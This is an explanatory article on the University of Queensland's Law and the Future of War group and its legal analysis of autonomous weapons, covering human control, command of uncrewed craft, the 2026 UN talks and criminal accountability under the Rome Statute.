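# The Law and the Future of War research group on accountability, human control and autonomous weapons

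## The research group and the legal rules it applies

The Law and the Future of War research group consists of lawyers at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, Australia, who study how existing law applies to new military technology. They mainly study autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Most of this work deals with international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict), which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. The group studies who has to obey that law when a machine selects the target, and who is accountable for an unlawful attack.

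Besides weapons, the catalogue of the group's work in the University of Queensland's *Research Papers* includes studies of uncrewed ships, radio spectrum, cyber operations and the medical enhancement of soldiers. Nearly all of this work has one to four authors, and the group has no joint doctrine, so other members don't necessarily share the views in any one paper.

### Members and funding

Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland who trained in Tartu and Helsinki, leads the group. He has taken part in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to his biography in the *AWS Legal Review Series*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, he has served on both academic and governmental delegations.

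Eve Massingham was a senior research fellow from September 2019 to August 2022, according to the University of Queensland's *Dr Eve Massingham*. She had spent most of her career with the Red Cross and has returned to it as regional legal adviser for the Pacific at the International Committee of the Red Cross. Simon McKenzie, formerly a research fellow in the group, is now a deputy head of school at Griffith Law School. Lauren Sanders joined the group after twenty years as a signals officer and legal officer in the Australian Army, according to the University of Queensland's *Dr Lauren Sanders*. She is now a research fellow at the Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, also at Queensland, according to the centre's *Dr. Lauren Sanders*. In November 2026 the University of Queensland still listed Massingham, McKenzie, Sanders and Liivoja as members, all but Liivoja with honorary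 or adjunct titles.

Several co-authors are almost as important. Tim McFarland wrote a 2020 book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, and later a paper on the minimum human intervention an attack requires. Damian Copeland works on the legal review of weapons, in which a state examines whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Both are on the university's list, which gives no post for either. Brendan Walker-Munro, who is not on the list, wrote the group's papers on civil liability and manufacturers' liability. An undated Startup Daily profile, *Brendan Walker-Munro*, describes him as a senior research fellow in the group.

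In March 2019 the University of Queensland announced a five-year, $9 million programme on the ethics and law of autonomous defence systems, which Liivoja would lead with Jai Galliott of the University of New South Wales in Canberra. The money came from the Australian Government's Next Generation Technologies Fund, according to the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019). It reached the researchers through the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, which had $50 million over seven years to develop "trustworthy smart-machine technologies" for defence. The centre's founding members included the Department of Defence and the arms company BAE Systems Australia, according to the Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed*. In the University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military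 systems*, Liivoja describes the centre's support for "useful gadgets", including weapons that operate "without a real-time human trigger-puller".

The centre exists to develop the kind of machine whose lawfulness the group examines, and readers may weigh that when judging the group's work. At the launch, Liivoja said one aim of the research was to clarify how autonomy "can enhance compliance with the law". *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, a policy brief by Massingham and McKenzie, carries a disclaimer that the views are the author's own and do not necessarily reflect those of the Australian Government or any other institution. The disclaimer proves little either way, but the arguments rest on published treaties, so anyone can check them against the texts.

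The funded programme ended in June 2024, according to the dates in the University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*. Some of its work then moved to the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, of which Liivoja is a director. The Queensland law school published the group's podcast, which Sanders and McKenzie edit and produce, until July 2024, and the institute has published it since, according to the notes to Law and the Future of War's *International Criminal Law and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Queensland also published the report on an expert meeting on legal review in Sydney in April 2024, while the institute published its successor, by Copeland and Liivoja, on a meeting in Geneva in March 2025. Old colleagues still write together from their new institutions. In July 2026 McKenzie and Liivoja gave a joint conference paper on software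 that helps people choose targets.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The definition at the top of this section follows the US Department of Defense's, and some weapons already in service meet it. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a clear example. Its operators launch it from behind the battle zone towards a chosen area, where it circles, searches for anything that emits radar signals, and attacks what it finds without further human approval. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems*, a guide the group issued in October 2020, gives another example, the close-in guns that have defended ships and bases against incoming fire for decades.

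The group uses a looser definition, covering weapon systems that can select and engage targets "with some significant degree of autonomy". It holds that autonomy comes in degrees and that no machine is fully autonomous, since a person must at least decide when, where and for what purpose to switch the weapon on. The group drops the word "lethal" because it makes no difference to the legal analysis, and dislikes "killer robots" because it considers the phrase inaccurate and intended to prejudge the debate.

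Some governments define autonomous weapons quite differently. In 2018 China proposed that the term cover only lethal weapons that nobody can control or stop at any point during their task, that strike indiscriminately, and that learn in ways exceeding human expectations. No weapon fitted that description when the group wrote its guide, and the group did not expect one to in the foreseeable future. Under broader definitions, autonomous weapons have existed for decades.

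The guide criticises the way people sometimes choose definitions to suit the regulation they want. That is fair, but the criticism also applies to people who think existing law is enough. Their view is easier to defend when the standard example is a ship's gun or a radar-hunting munition such as the Harpy than when it is a machine that changes its behaviour in the field. The broad definition still seems more useful to a lawyer, since it covers weapons that armed forces actually have, but it would be a mistake to apply conclusions about the Harpy to everything else in the category.

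### The rules on attack

Most arguments in this debate rely on three rules about attacks. All three are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and they also bind states as customary international law.

- **Distinction.** Armed forces may direct attacks only at military targets: enemy combatants, members of organised armed groups, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects.
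- **Proportionality.** Nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they can foresee is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. The rule tolerates some civilian deaths, and it turns on what the attacker could foresee, whatever the eventual toll.
- **Precautions.** Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do what is feasible to check that the target is lawful, to keep civilian harm down and, where possible, to warn the people in danger.

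"Attack" here includes violence used in defence and violence that kills nobody, so the ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles falls under the same rules as the Harpy.

Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues set out the group's starting position in a short article for the research centre's blog in September 2020. In their scenario, a commander has a land-based autonomous weapon that finds and attacks armed vehicles. It has passed its tests and its legal review, but it cannot clearly identify people. They see no legal problem with using it in a patrolled zone with no civilians inside. In farming country where the locals carry small arms against predators, the commander might still use it, with settings adjusted to the place. In a dense city with a lot of crime and unrest, its use would be "legally problematic". The legal answer changes because a sensible commander should expect the same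 weapon to act differently in each place.

That makes a great deal depend on what the attacker expects, and the law has never fixed how confident an attacker must be. Liivoja and colleagues suggest that the standard is arguably that of the reasonable military commander, which comes from the rule on proportionality. A commander who fires a well-tested artillery round at a verified target, far from any civilians, is not responsible if a freak misfire kills some. Autonomous systems are harder to predict than artillery rounds, so Liivoja and colleagues want thorough testing, and users who know enough about the weapon to understand what will happen when they switch it on. Writing on the blog of a body that develops autonomous systems, they also accept that no user could ever be confident enough about some systems, and that using such a weapon would never be lawful.

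As evidence that users can reach the necessary confidence, they cite the Aegis Combat System, which warships already use. Aegis shows that this is possible in at least one setting, but it is weak evidence that it would be possible on a city street. They come close to admitting this when they remark that sea mines can be highly automated and still lawful because of where they are, while a similar weapon on land would be more likely to break the rules.

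### Who owes the duties

When an attack breaks the rules, the state's responsibility is separate from any individual's criminal guilt. A state must make reparation for a breach of international law, such as by paying compensation, if the conduct legally counts as its own (attribution). To convict an individual, a prosecutor must prove that this particular person committed a defined crime with the required intent or knowledge (the mental element). A state may therefore owe compensation for an attack even if no court could convict anyone for it, and convicting a soldier does not release the state from its duty to make reparation.

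The group's texts are not quite consistent about who bears the legal duties. Massingham and McKenzie write in their brief that humanitarian law and international criminal law focus on the conduct of humans, "not the conduct of States", but the 2020 article, which they also co-authored, places the duties on individuals and states alike. The article is right, because states are the parties to these treaties. A reader who took the brief literally would overlook the responsibility of states.

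Neither text places any duty on the weapon, and the rest of the group's work depends on this premise. The group rejects the common argument that autonomous weapons are illegal because a machine cannot tell a civilian from a soldier or judge whether an attack is excessive. It replies that this argument treats the weapon as a combatant. An artillery shell cannot tell a civilian from a soldier either, but nobody concludes that artillery is illegal, because the gunner has to make the distinction before firing. In the group's view, a machine does not "apply" law, so the question is whether people can use it lawfully, given what they know about it and the place where they mean to send it. States in the UN expert group have accepted at least that the obligations do not belong to the machine.

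This reading of the treaties is hard to fault, since they expressly place the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack. But while a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, an autonomous weapon may choose among targets its user has never seen. Identifying who owes the duty therefore doesn't settle whether that person can fulfil it with a given weapon. How much control or command that requires is a separate dispute.

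The group also starts from the position that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so general law governs them. A few might fall under the ban on anti-personnel landmines or the limits on booby-traps. Any weapon is unlawful in itself if its normal intended use would cause unnecessary suffering, strike civilians and soldiers without distinction, or do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. A particular autonomous weapon could fail one of these tests, but Liivoja and colleagues see no reason to think that all autonomous weapons must. They take no position on whether states should ban them.

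The researchers' view of the Martens Clause, which appears in many treaties on the law of war, is more contested. Where no specific treaty rule exists, the clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Someone who finds it abhorrent to let a machine choose whom to kill might well look there for a prohibition. The researchers think the clause has had limited relevance to weapons since 1977, when Additional Protocol I set out the general rules on weapons, though they acknowledge considerable disagreement about this. An opponent could point out that the Protocol repeats the clause in its first article, which suggests that its drafters did not think they had made it redundant.

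There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, as in 2020. On 21 November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons closed in Geneva without opening treaty negotiations, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled, as Løvold (2026) reported from the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The 128 countries involved will continue talks until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2023), found that after a decade of talks no one disputed that humanitarian law covers these weapons, but that the interpretation of several rules was still unclear or disputed.

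Much of that dispute concerns what critics call the accountability gap, or sometimes the responsibility gap. They fear that an autonomous weapon will cause serious unlawful harm and that nobody will be held accountable. The person who switched it on did not choose the victims and may not have foreseen that the weapon would choose them, and a machine cannot be put on trial.

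## Human control, command and the rules on attack

Campaigners have long answered this worry with the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons, put the phrase at the centre of the debate in 2013, when it criticised the British government's policy on autonomous weapons and called for such control over every individual attack. The phrase caught on partly because it captures what most people already believe, that it is unacceptable for a weapon to use force with nobody in control of it, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, with no idea what will happen next, isn't really in control.

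States and scholars disagree about nearly everything in between. Article 36 later asked for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, the chance for timely human intervention, and accountability. It is harder to say how large an area one "individual attack" may cover or how many hours it may last, and whether the Harpy counts as controlled could depend on the answer. Meaningful human control is still a proposed legal duty. The Queensland researchers started instead by asking how much control the existing rules on attack already require.

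### How much intervention an attack requires

McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022) gives the group's most direct answer on human control. McFarland distinguishes two kinds of control over weapons. The first, which he calls human intervention, is the direct handling of the weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling the trigger. The second is everything armed forces do around that handling, including weapons reviews, training, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets. Autonomy takes people out of the direct handling, so he asks how far that can go before someone breaks the law.

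He argues that the duties on attack fall on people, and that people who owe a duty must keep the practical ability to meet it. With a weapon, they need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough power to change what the weapon does when circumstances change. He concludes that the law requires whatever degree of intervention gives the responsible people that information and power, even though no treaty states a minimum.

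The argument depends mostly on the claim that people must keep the ability to meet their duties. Additional Protocol I doesn't spell this out, but it is hard to reject, because a duty to check the target would mean little if a commander could escape it by choosing a weapon that makes checking impossible. It is harder to settle when people must have that ability. Before launching a Harpy, its operators can find out whether any civilian radar is working in the search area and how long the munition will circle. If nothing there is likely to change in that time, what they know at launch can largely replace the ability to intervene later. If an airport might switch on its radar in the meantime, they need a way to call the munition off, or a different weapon.

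McFarland tests the argument on older weapons. He notes that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard of intervention, but that armed forces often work with much less in practice. They cannot steer every missile in flight, and they may leave land and sea mines in place for a considerable time without direct supervision. If these weapons can be lawful, the law cannot require armed forces to be able to intervene at every moment.

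An unguided missile is the easier case, because it flies for a short time towards a place that somebody has just chosen. A sea mine may wait for weeks for a ship that nobody has identified, which makes it much more like an autonomous weapon. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control, and it requires anchored contact mines to become harmless once they break loose. Sea mines therefore support McFarland's point that a long gap between the human decision and the explosion can be lawful. The convention also shows that states once thought a weapon with such a gap needed its own rules, which is what the campaigners say about autonomous weapons.

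McFarland treats the question of how much intervention is enough as one of risk management. The user of a manual weapon has to operate it in a certain way. When a weapon operates autonomously, its control system takes over part of the operator's role, and the responsible person has to watch for and respond to developments that would "unacceptably increase the risk" of a violation. He names three sources of risk specific to autonomous weapons: the behaviour of complex software, the tendency of automated systems to fail in situations their developers did not prepare them for, and "runaway failure" when nobody can step in.

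McFarland's test is useful to someone planning an attack. Under it, a commander should demand more means of intervention for a long search near a city than for a short one over open sea, and fewer if testing shows that the weapon rarely goes wrong. But the test doesn't establish how many are enough. The hard cases depend on what "unacceptably" means, and in the summary of the article that he published through the group, McFarland gives factors to consider but no cut-off. This doesn't defeat the test, since the rule on proportionality has no number in it either. But that rule does specify what to compare, and McFarland's test needs a similar comparison, perhaps with the risk of violations if soldiers attacked the same target with a manual weapon.

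Even that comparison could mislead, because a hundred munitions running the same software may all make the same mistake within an hour, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary. An average error rate would not show this, so McFarland is right to list runaway failure separately. A threshold that accounted for such failures would probably require a way to halt a large attack even where each weapon posed a low risk.

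### Control before the attack

Australia calls the wider set of measures its "system of control" and presented it to the UN expert group in 2019. The system applies control in layers, from design and testing, through training and rules of engagement, to the orders for a particular mission. Sanders took up this system in her 2024 work, and McFarland relies on the same idea when he writes that a responsible person must operate a weapon consistently with the state's overall system of control.

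This is a convincing description of how armed forces work, since the soldier who pulls a trigger has rarely made every decision behind the shot. But the layers help only if what people learn in one reaches the next. If testers discover that a weapon's sensor confuses tractors with armoured vehicles in heavy dust, that protects nobody unless the commander in dry farming country hears about it and can act on it. A state could also have an impressive system on paper while the person who decides on the attack knows too little to meet the duty of precaution.

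The side under attack must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from the effects of enemy attacks, most simply by keeping military installations away from them. *Taking Care Against the Computer* (2021), McKenzie and Massingham's article on military operations against digital infrastructure, discusses this duty. It is harder to meet in computer networks, where military and civilian traffic often share cables and radio spectrum. Automation adds to the difficulty because an automated operation can move too fast for anyone to separate the two once it has begun. Much of the care therefore has to come earlier, from the people who design and set up the systems. The attacker must still take precautions even when the defender has taken none.

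### Command of ships and aircraft

Lawyers in the group have also examined the older idea of command, the legal authority of a member of the armed forces over a unit, with responsibility for its conduct. *Command in the Age of Autonomy* (Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja, 2020) objects that the UN expert group had been preoccupied with control over target selection and had not examined how control relates to command.

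The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to be under the command of a commissioned officer. Customary law, as set out in the 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare, has a similar requirement for military aircraft, but the commander need not be an officer. A craft that does not meet the requirement is not legally a warship or military aircraft, so it lacks the belligerent rights of one, above all the right to take part in hostilities. Command cannot serve as a general requirement for autonomous weapons, because the rule does not cover robots on land and a missile needs no commander of its own. A craft that is under the required command must still comply with the rules on attack.

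In their 2020 post, Massingham and colleagues see no great difficulty with remote-controlled craft, whose operator is merely somewhere else. They think the same is arguably true of a preprogrammed craft, because it stays within instructions written by people under military discipline. The Australian, New Zealand and Danish forces already include such craft in their definitions of military aircraft, as does a 2013 expert manual on air and missile warfare. Neither the forces nor the manual explain this in detail, and the national definitions set no apparent limit on how autonomous the craft may be. A craft that learns from its surroundings is a harder case. Massingham and colleagues leave open whether it would be enough for a member of the armed forces to supervise the learning. They say only that, at some point, a craft could become so autonomous that nobody commands it any more.

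Two years later, Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie tried to find that point in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* (2022) by following the method of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They began with the ordinary meaning of "under the command", but militaries have understood the phrase in various ways. Its context and the treaties' object and purpose were also inconclusive. They then turned to the drafting history and what states have done since, which supported the view that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, and that the right question is whether the system is fulfilling "the intent of the commander".

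This is a sensible reading of a rule that has always covered admirals far from their ships. Its least secure step is relying partly on state practice. In 2020 the same three lawyers warned that, without a proper debate, the states already deploying autonomous craft might settle the law through their own practice. This interpretation gives those states some of that influence, and their practice so far concerns remote-controlled and preprogrammed craft much more than craft that learn.

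An uncrewed naval vessel might be ordered to find and stop ships carrying arms to the enemy. Over several weeks, it might learn that ships on a certain route often carry arms, and begin waiting for them just inside a neutral country's waters, where its commander never meant it to go. Even if it found more arms this way, it would be fulfilling the commander's intent only if that intent was simply to intercept arms, and not if it included the ordinary limits that any naval officer would take for granted.

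The test works better when applied to the whole arrangement than moment by moment. The vessel would pass if the commander had good reason to expect it to stay within the intent, including its unstated limits, and could find out and correct it when it strayed. Applied moment by moment, the test would strip the vessel of warship status whenever it made a mistake, yet a crewed warship remains one when its helmsman disobeys an order. On the broader reading, a commander needs much the same information and power as McFarland's argument requires. A self-learning craft could pass if its learning stopped before deployment and somebody tested the result, but it would probably fail if it kept changing at sea while out of contact.

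### The case for a separate duty

In all these arguments, the law requires only as much human control as people need to comply with other rules, so the requirement shrinks as the machines improve. Supporters of a specific legal duty want a minimum that stays in place however good the machines become.

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, make the most developed case for human control. They argue that people should act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions and be in a position to answer for what it does, and that moral agents should make the decisions that affect life and death. By default, a person would have to choose the target, but states could agree on exceptions for particular uses, such as defence against incoming missiles. This rule is clearer for a commander than McFarland's risk test, because any attack outside the agreed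 exceptions needs a human choice of target. But it would forbid some attacks that the existing rules allow, including some uses of the Harpy, and the states that own such weapons would have to accept this.

McFarland could easily accept the fail-safe role, since it is another form of risk management. The demand for a moral agent is different because it doesn't depend on the error rate. In 2025 Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, raised an objection that likewise holds even if machines follow the rules on attack better than people do. A common defence of autonomous weapons is that they might one day make fewer unlawful attacks than frightened or vengeful soldiers, but that would not answer either point.

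The rules on attack limit violence but rarely require anyone to use all the force they permit. A soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy combatant, but may also decide not to. A weapon that applied the rules perfectly would not hold back unless someone had instructed it to. The Queensland argument does not address this objection, because it concerns compliance and the attack would be lawful. The group can fairly reply that the objection is a reason to change the law, not evidence of what it now requires. The Martens Clause might offer a way to bring the objection into existing law, but the group gives that clause little weight.

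Governments have also adopted many principles for the responsible use of military AI, and Liivoja's 2025 policy note discusses how these principles relate to binding law. The two are easy to confuse when both use terms like "appropriate human judgement". A government can drop a voluntary principle when it changes its policy, and following one does not excuse an unlawful attack.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

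States argued over the same points for much of 2026. The UN expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By July 2026 the requirement was in paragraph 36, with four specific measures for implementing it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep all four measures, and Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked them to keep the paragraph. The ICRC wanted to go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these are much less likely to turn out to be civilian at the moment of the strike.

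The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report uses the phrase "control and human judgment", a change of order that means "human" no longer clearly describes the control. Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Italy's delegate said that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That allows for McFarland's wider kind of control, in which people do most of the work before the attack.

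Brazil, Norway and Ireland complained that the group had removed the text's mention of the need for reliable and predictable weapons whose actions people can trace. Norway added that the group had also removed a requirement for humans to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The ICRC welcomed the statement that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but called the lack of specific operational guidance a "missed opportunity".

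These losses affect the Queensland argument as well as the campaigners'. The responsible person in McFarland's account needs to know how the weapon will behave, which is impossible if the weapon is unpredictable. The group already accepts that, for this reason, some systems could never be used lawfully, but the September text does little to help a commander recognise them.

Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that the words about control and human judgment set no new standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to a United Nations transcript of the session's last day. The delegate also said that they do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Liivoja and Massingham's view of command is very close to this second point. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. The United States, by contrast, praised the paragraphs on control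 and judgment as a critical advance, though it still wanted more work on how existing rules apply.

The November review conference did not settle which reading will prevail. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the next two years should be spent working out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate.

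Australia's position is close to the research group's. In a statement of May 2025, its Permanent Mission to the UN in New York welcomed the growing agreement that humanitarian law applies to all weapon systems and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them. In 2023, Australia had joined the United States, Britain and others in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. Australian delegates were also among the "Friends of the Chair", who gathered other countries' views for the expert group's chair, as the chair explained in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a document from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament. Australia did not speak when states discussed the final report at the preparatory meeting in September 2026.

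## Criminal responsibility of individuals

The UN expert group stated that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but this leaves open whether a court could convict any of the people behind the weapon.

### The accountability gap argument

The best-known argument that it often could not is in Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which the organisation wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It concerns "fully autonomous weapons", which would choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The argument takes the possible defendants one at a time:

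1. The weapon cannot be guilty. It has no intentions, international courts try only natural persons, and punishment would neither deter it nor mean anything to it.
2. Operators and commanders are directly guilty only in rare cases, where they had both the intention and the ability to commit a crime by misusing the weapon.
3. Programmers and manufacturers usually neither intend nor foresee the unlawful act.
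4. Commanders also escape command responsibility, the doctrine that punishes them for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A machine lacks the state of mind for a crime, so there is no crime for the commander to answer for. Even without that obstacle, the commander may have had no reason to expect the act, or no time to stop it.
5. Civil courts do not fill the gap. American law shields the armed forces and their contractors from most such claims, victims would struggle to prove that complex software was defective, and compensation without fault condemns nobody.

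Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban these weapons. The second premise allows for some convictions, so the dispute is about harm that nobody intended. Human Rights Watch uses "criminal acts" to mean unlawful acts that would be crimes if someone had committed them with intent. The gap therefore consists largely of serious harm that the law doesn't count as a crime, because nobody had the required state of mind.

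The two sides also have different weapons in mind. The Queensland group includes ships' close-in guns, which Human Rights Watch treated only as precursors of the weapons it feared.

In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch extended its case to human rights law, which also covers police use of these weapons in peacetime, and argued that they would violate victims' right to a remedy. Some governments still support its original argument about the accountability gap. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the countries that raised it at UN talks in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

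### What a prosecutor must prove

Massingham and McKenzie (2021), in *Testing knowledge*, accept much of the second premise. Their chapter concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave international crimes under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998. As they read the Statute, a prosecutor must generally prove the mental element by showing that the accused either acted deliberately and meant the prohibited result to happen, or went ahead knowing that it was "virtually certain". Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk of causing harm, is not enough.

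Massingham and McKenzie think it would be "very difficult" to prosecute an individual when a weapon has "gone rogue" by learning in the field and rewriting its own code, overriding an instruction not to target civilians. The operator may not have been virtually certain that the weapon would attack these people, or that they were civilians. This passage suggests that the group is not firmly sceptical about the accountability gap.

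The court's own judgments support their reading. Carrie McDougall, an international criminal lawyer who has represented Australia in negotiations on amending the Rome Statute, cites the *Katanga* case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (2019). The trial judges in that case required virtual certainty, meaning that the accused must find it "nigh on impossible" to imagine that the result will not follow. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the prosecutor must also prove that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack and knew that they were civilians.

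Massingham and McKenzie think the drafters deliberately chose, as a matter of policy, to punish only people who intended the unlawful outcome, either directly or in the sense of knowing that it was virtually certain. The threshold is the same for a gunner as for the user of an autonomous weapon. Someone who designs or uses such a weapon to attack civilians commits a crime under the Statute.

That is a fair account of the text, but it doesn't show that the decision still makes sense. The drafters finished in 1998, fifteen years before governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN. A person picked the target for most weapons then in use, so it was natural to ask what that person intended. When the weapon picks the target, any person at fault is more likely to have taken a bad risk, which the Statute mostly doesn't criminalize.

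### What review records could show

The chapter's practical proposal relies on the legal review of new weapons. A review of a conventional weapon normally records its range, effects and failure rate. For an autonomous weapon, Massingham and McKenzie would add the data used to train it, how predictable it is, and any evidence that it teaches itself. Not every soldier needs all of this information, but Massingham and McKenzie want armed forces to document who received which parts and to make those records available to investigators, who could then establish what a commander or operator could have known.

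This would be useful evidence, because a commander who had signed for a warning that the weapon could not tell buses from trucks would struggle to plead ignorance. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) take up the idea, citing the chapter, in their SIPRI report *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They add that weapons manuals can include reviewers' recommendations, so that a user who departs from the manual gives the prosecutor evidence of intent or knowledge.

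Records can also help the defence. Massingham and McKenzie acknowledge that a review may provide evidence that the user acted lawfully "or vice versa", but they don't say how often it would do so at the ICC. If the review found that the weapon usually works, the prosecutor can prove that the commander knew a mistake was unlikely, which helps the defence. Better records make facts easier to prove without lowering the threshold those facts must meet.

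### An invented example: the bus

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends an autonomous weapon to find and destroy vehicles carrying military radar. The weapon instead destroys a civilian bus and kills the passengers. The outcome of a trial depends on what the commander knew and which test the court applies.

| What the commander intended or knew | Intent or virtual certainty (Rome Statute) | Recklessness |
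|---|---|---|
| Meant the weapon to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew that 5% of its attacks hit civilian vehicles by mistake | Not guilty, because 5% is far from certain | Guilty if the risk was unjustified |
| Had no warning of such mistakes | Not guilty | Not guilty, because the commander foresaw no risk |

The two tests differ only in the middle row, and even there not every commander would be guilty under a recklessness test. A 5% risk might be justified on a desert road that only the army uses, but hard to justify on a bus route at rush hour. McDougall doubts that recklessness could be proved where a weapon has passed testing and its user has taken proper care, since a reasonable person might have done the same.

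If the commander sends a hundred of these weapons, each to attack one vehicle, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will hit a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. This is only a rough guide, because shared software makes independent mistakes unlikely. The commander could then be virtually certain that some civilians would die, without knowing which.

It is unclear whether that would be enough. A charge of attacking civilians would probably still fail, because the commander did not want civilians to be the object of any attack. A charge of wilful killing or murder seems more likely to succeed, since it can rest on the commander's awareness that deaths will occur in the ordinary course of events. But a court might consider each attack separately, which would bring the figure back down to 5%. In an international conflict, the prosecutor could also consider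 charging the commander with launching an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

McDougall gives two further cases in which a conviction is realistic even though nobody set out to kill civilians. In one, the commander knows that the weapon cannot reliably tell who is taking part in the fighting, but sends it into an area full of civilians anyway. In the other, a programming error makes the weapon strike indiscriminately, and somebody decides to keep using the weapon after the error is discovered.

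If an operator saw the bus on a screen and could have called off the attack but did not, the law is less clear. Bo and colleagues point out that the states negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act, and dropped it. Additional Protocol I, however, requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so. If the weapon moved too fast for anyone to intervene, the operator made no real choice that a court could punish.

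### Recklessness in other courts

Massingham and McKenzie's conclusion applies only to the ICC, and other courts may apply different tests. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully". The ICRC, in its commentary, and international criminal tribunals have interpreted that word to include recklessness, though Bo and colleagues note that this remains debated. A national court applying the Protocol's standard could therefore convict the commander in the middle row when the ICC could not. Some states even punish certain war crimes committed through negligence.

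The ICC's own position is also open to dispute. Scholars disagree about whether "intentionally" in the Statute's provision on attacking civilians means the same as the general requirement of intent and knowledge. If it also covered a person who foresees a likely result and accepts it, as intent does in some civil-law systems under the name *dolus eventualis*, a commander who accepted a high probability of hitting civilians might be guilty. A 5% probability would still be a difficult case. Marta Bo, an international criminal lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, examined this provision in a 2021 article. Most legal authority currently supports the Queensland reading.

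Under both tests, ignorance protects the accused. This is awkward because people tend to trust automated systems and stop checking them, so a user may never become aware of the risk, and without awareness there is no recklessness. The greatest value of the distribution records that Massingham and McKenzie propose may be that they would make such ignorance harder to claim.

### McFarland's answer and McDougall's reply

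Other members of the group have been less willing to concede that a gap exists. McDougall quotes an earlier argument by McFarland that using a weapon is already illegal if nobody has enough control over it to take the required precautions. If somebody does take those precautions, McFarland argues, the precautions amount to control, which closes the gap.

McDougall is not persuaded, because the law does not require weapons or soldiers to be free of error. An army could therefore test a weapon thoroughly, take every feasible precaution and use it lawfully, and the weapon could still kill civilians in a way nobody predicted. Its user would then lack the state of mind required for a war crime.

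McDougall's argument is the stronger one. The other half of McFarland's dilemma also has a problem, because neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute makes a failure to take precautions a war crime, as Bo and colleagues point out. Using an uncontrollable weapon may well be illegal, as McFarland says, but a prosecutor may still be unable to convict anyone for it.

McFarland himself has been more pessimistic about prosecuting programmers. In 2014 he and Tim McCormack, another specialist in the law of war, concluded that prosecutors were unlikely to win convictions against weapon developers for aiding a war crime under existing law. Most developers finish their work before the conflict begins, and the Rome Statute requires proof that they acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. McDougall adds that an accomplice is liable only if someone else has committed the main crime, and in the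 hard cases nobody has.

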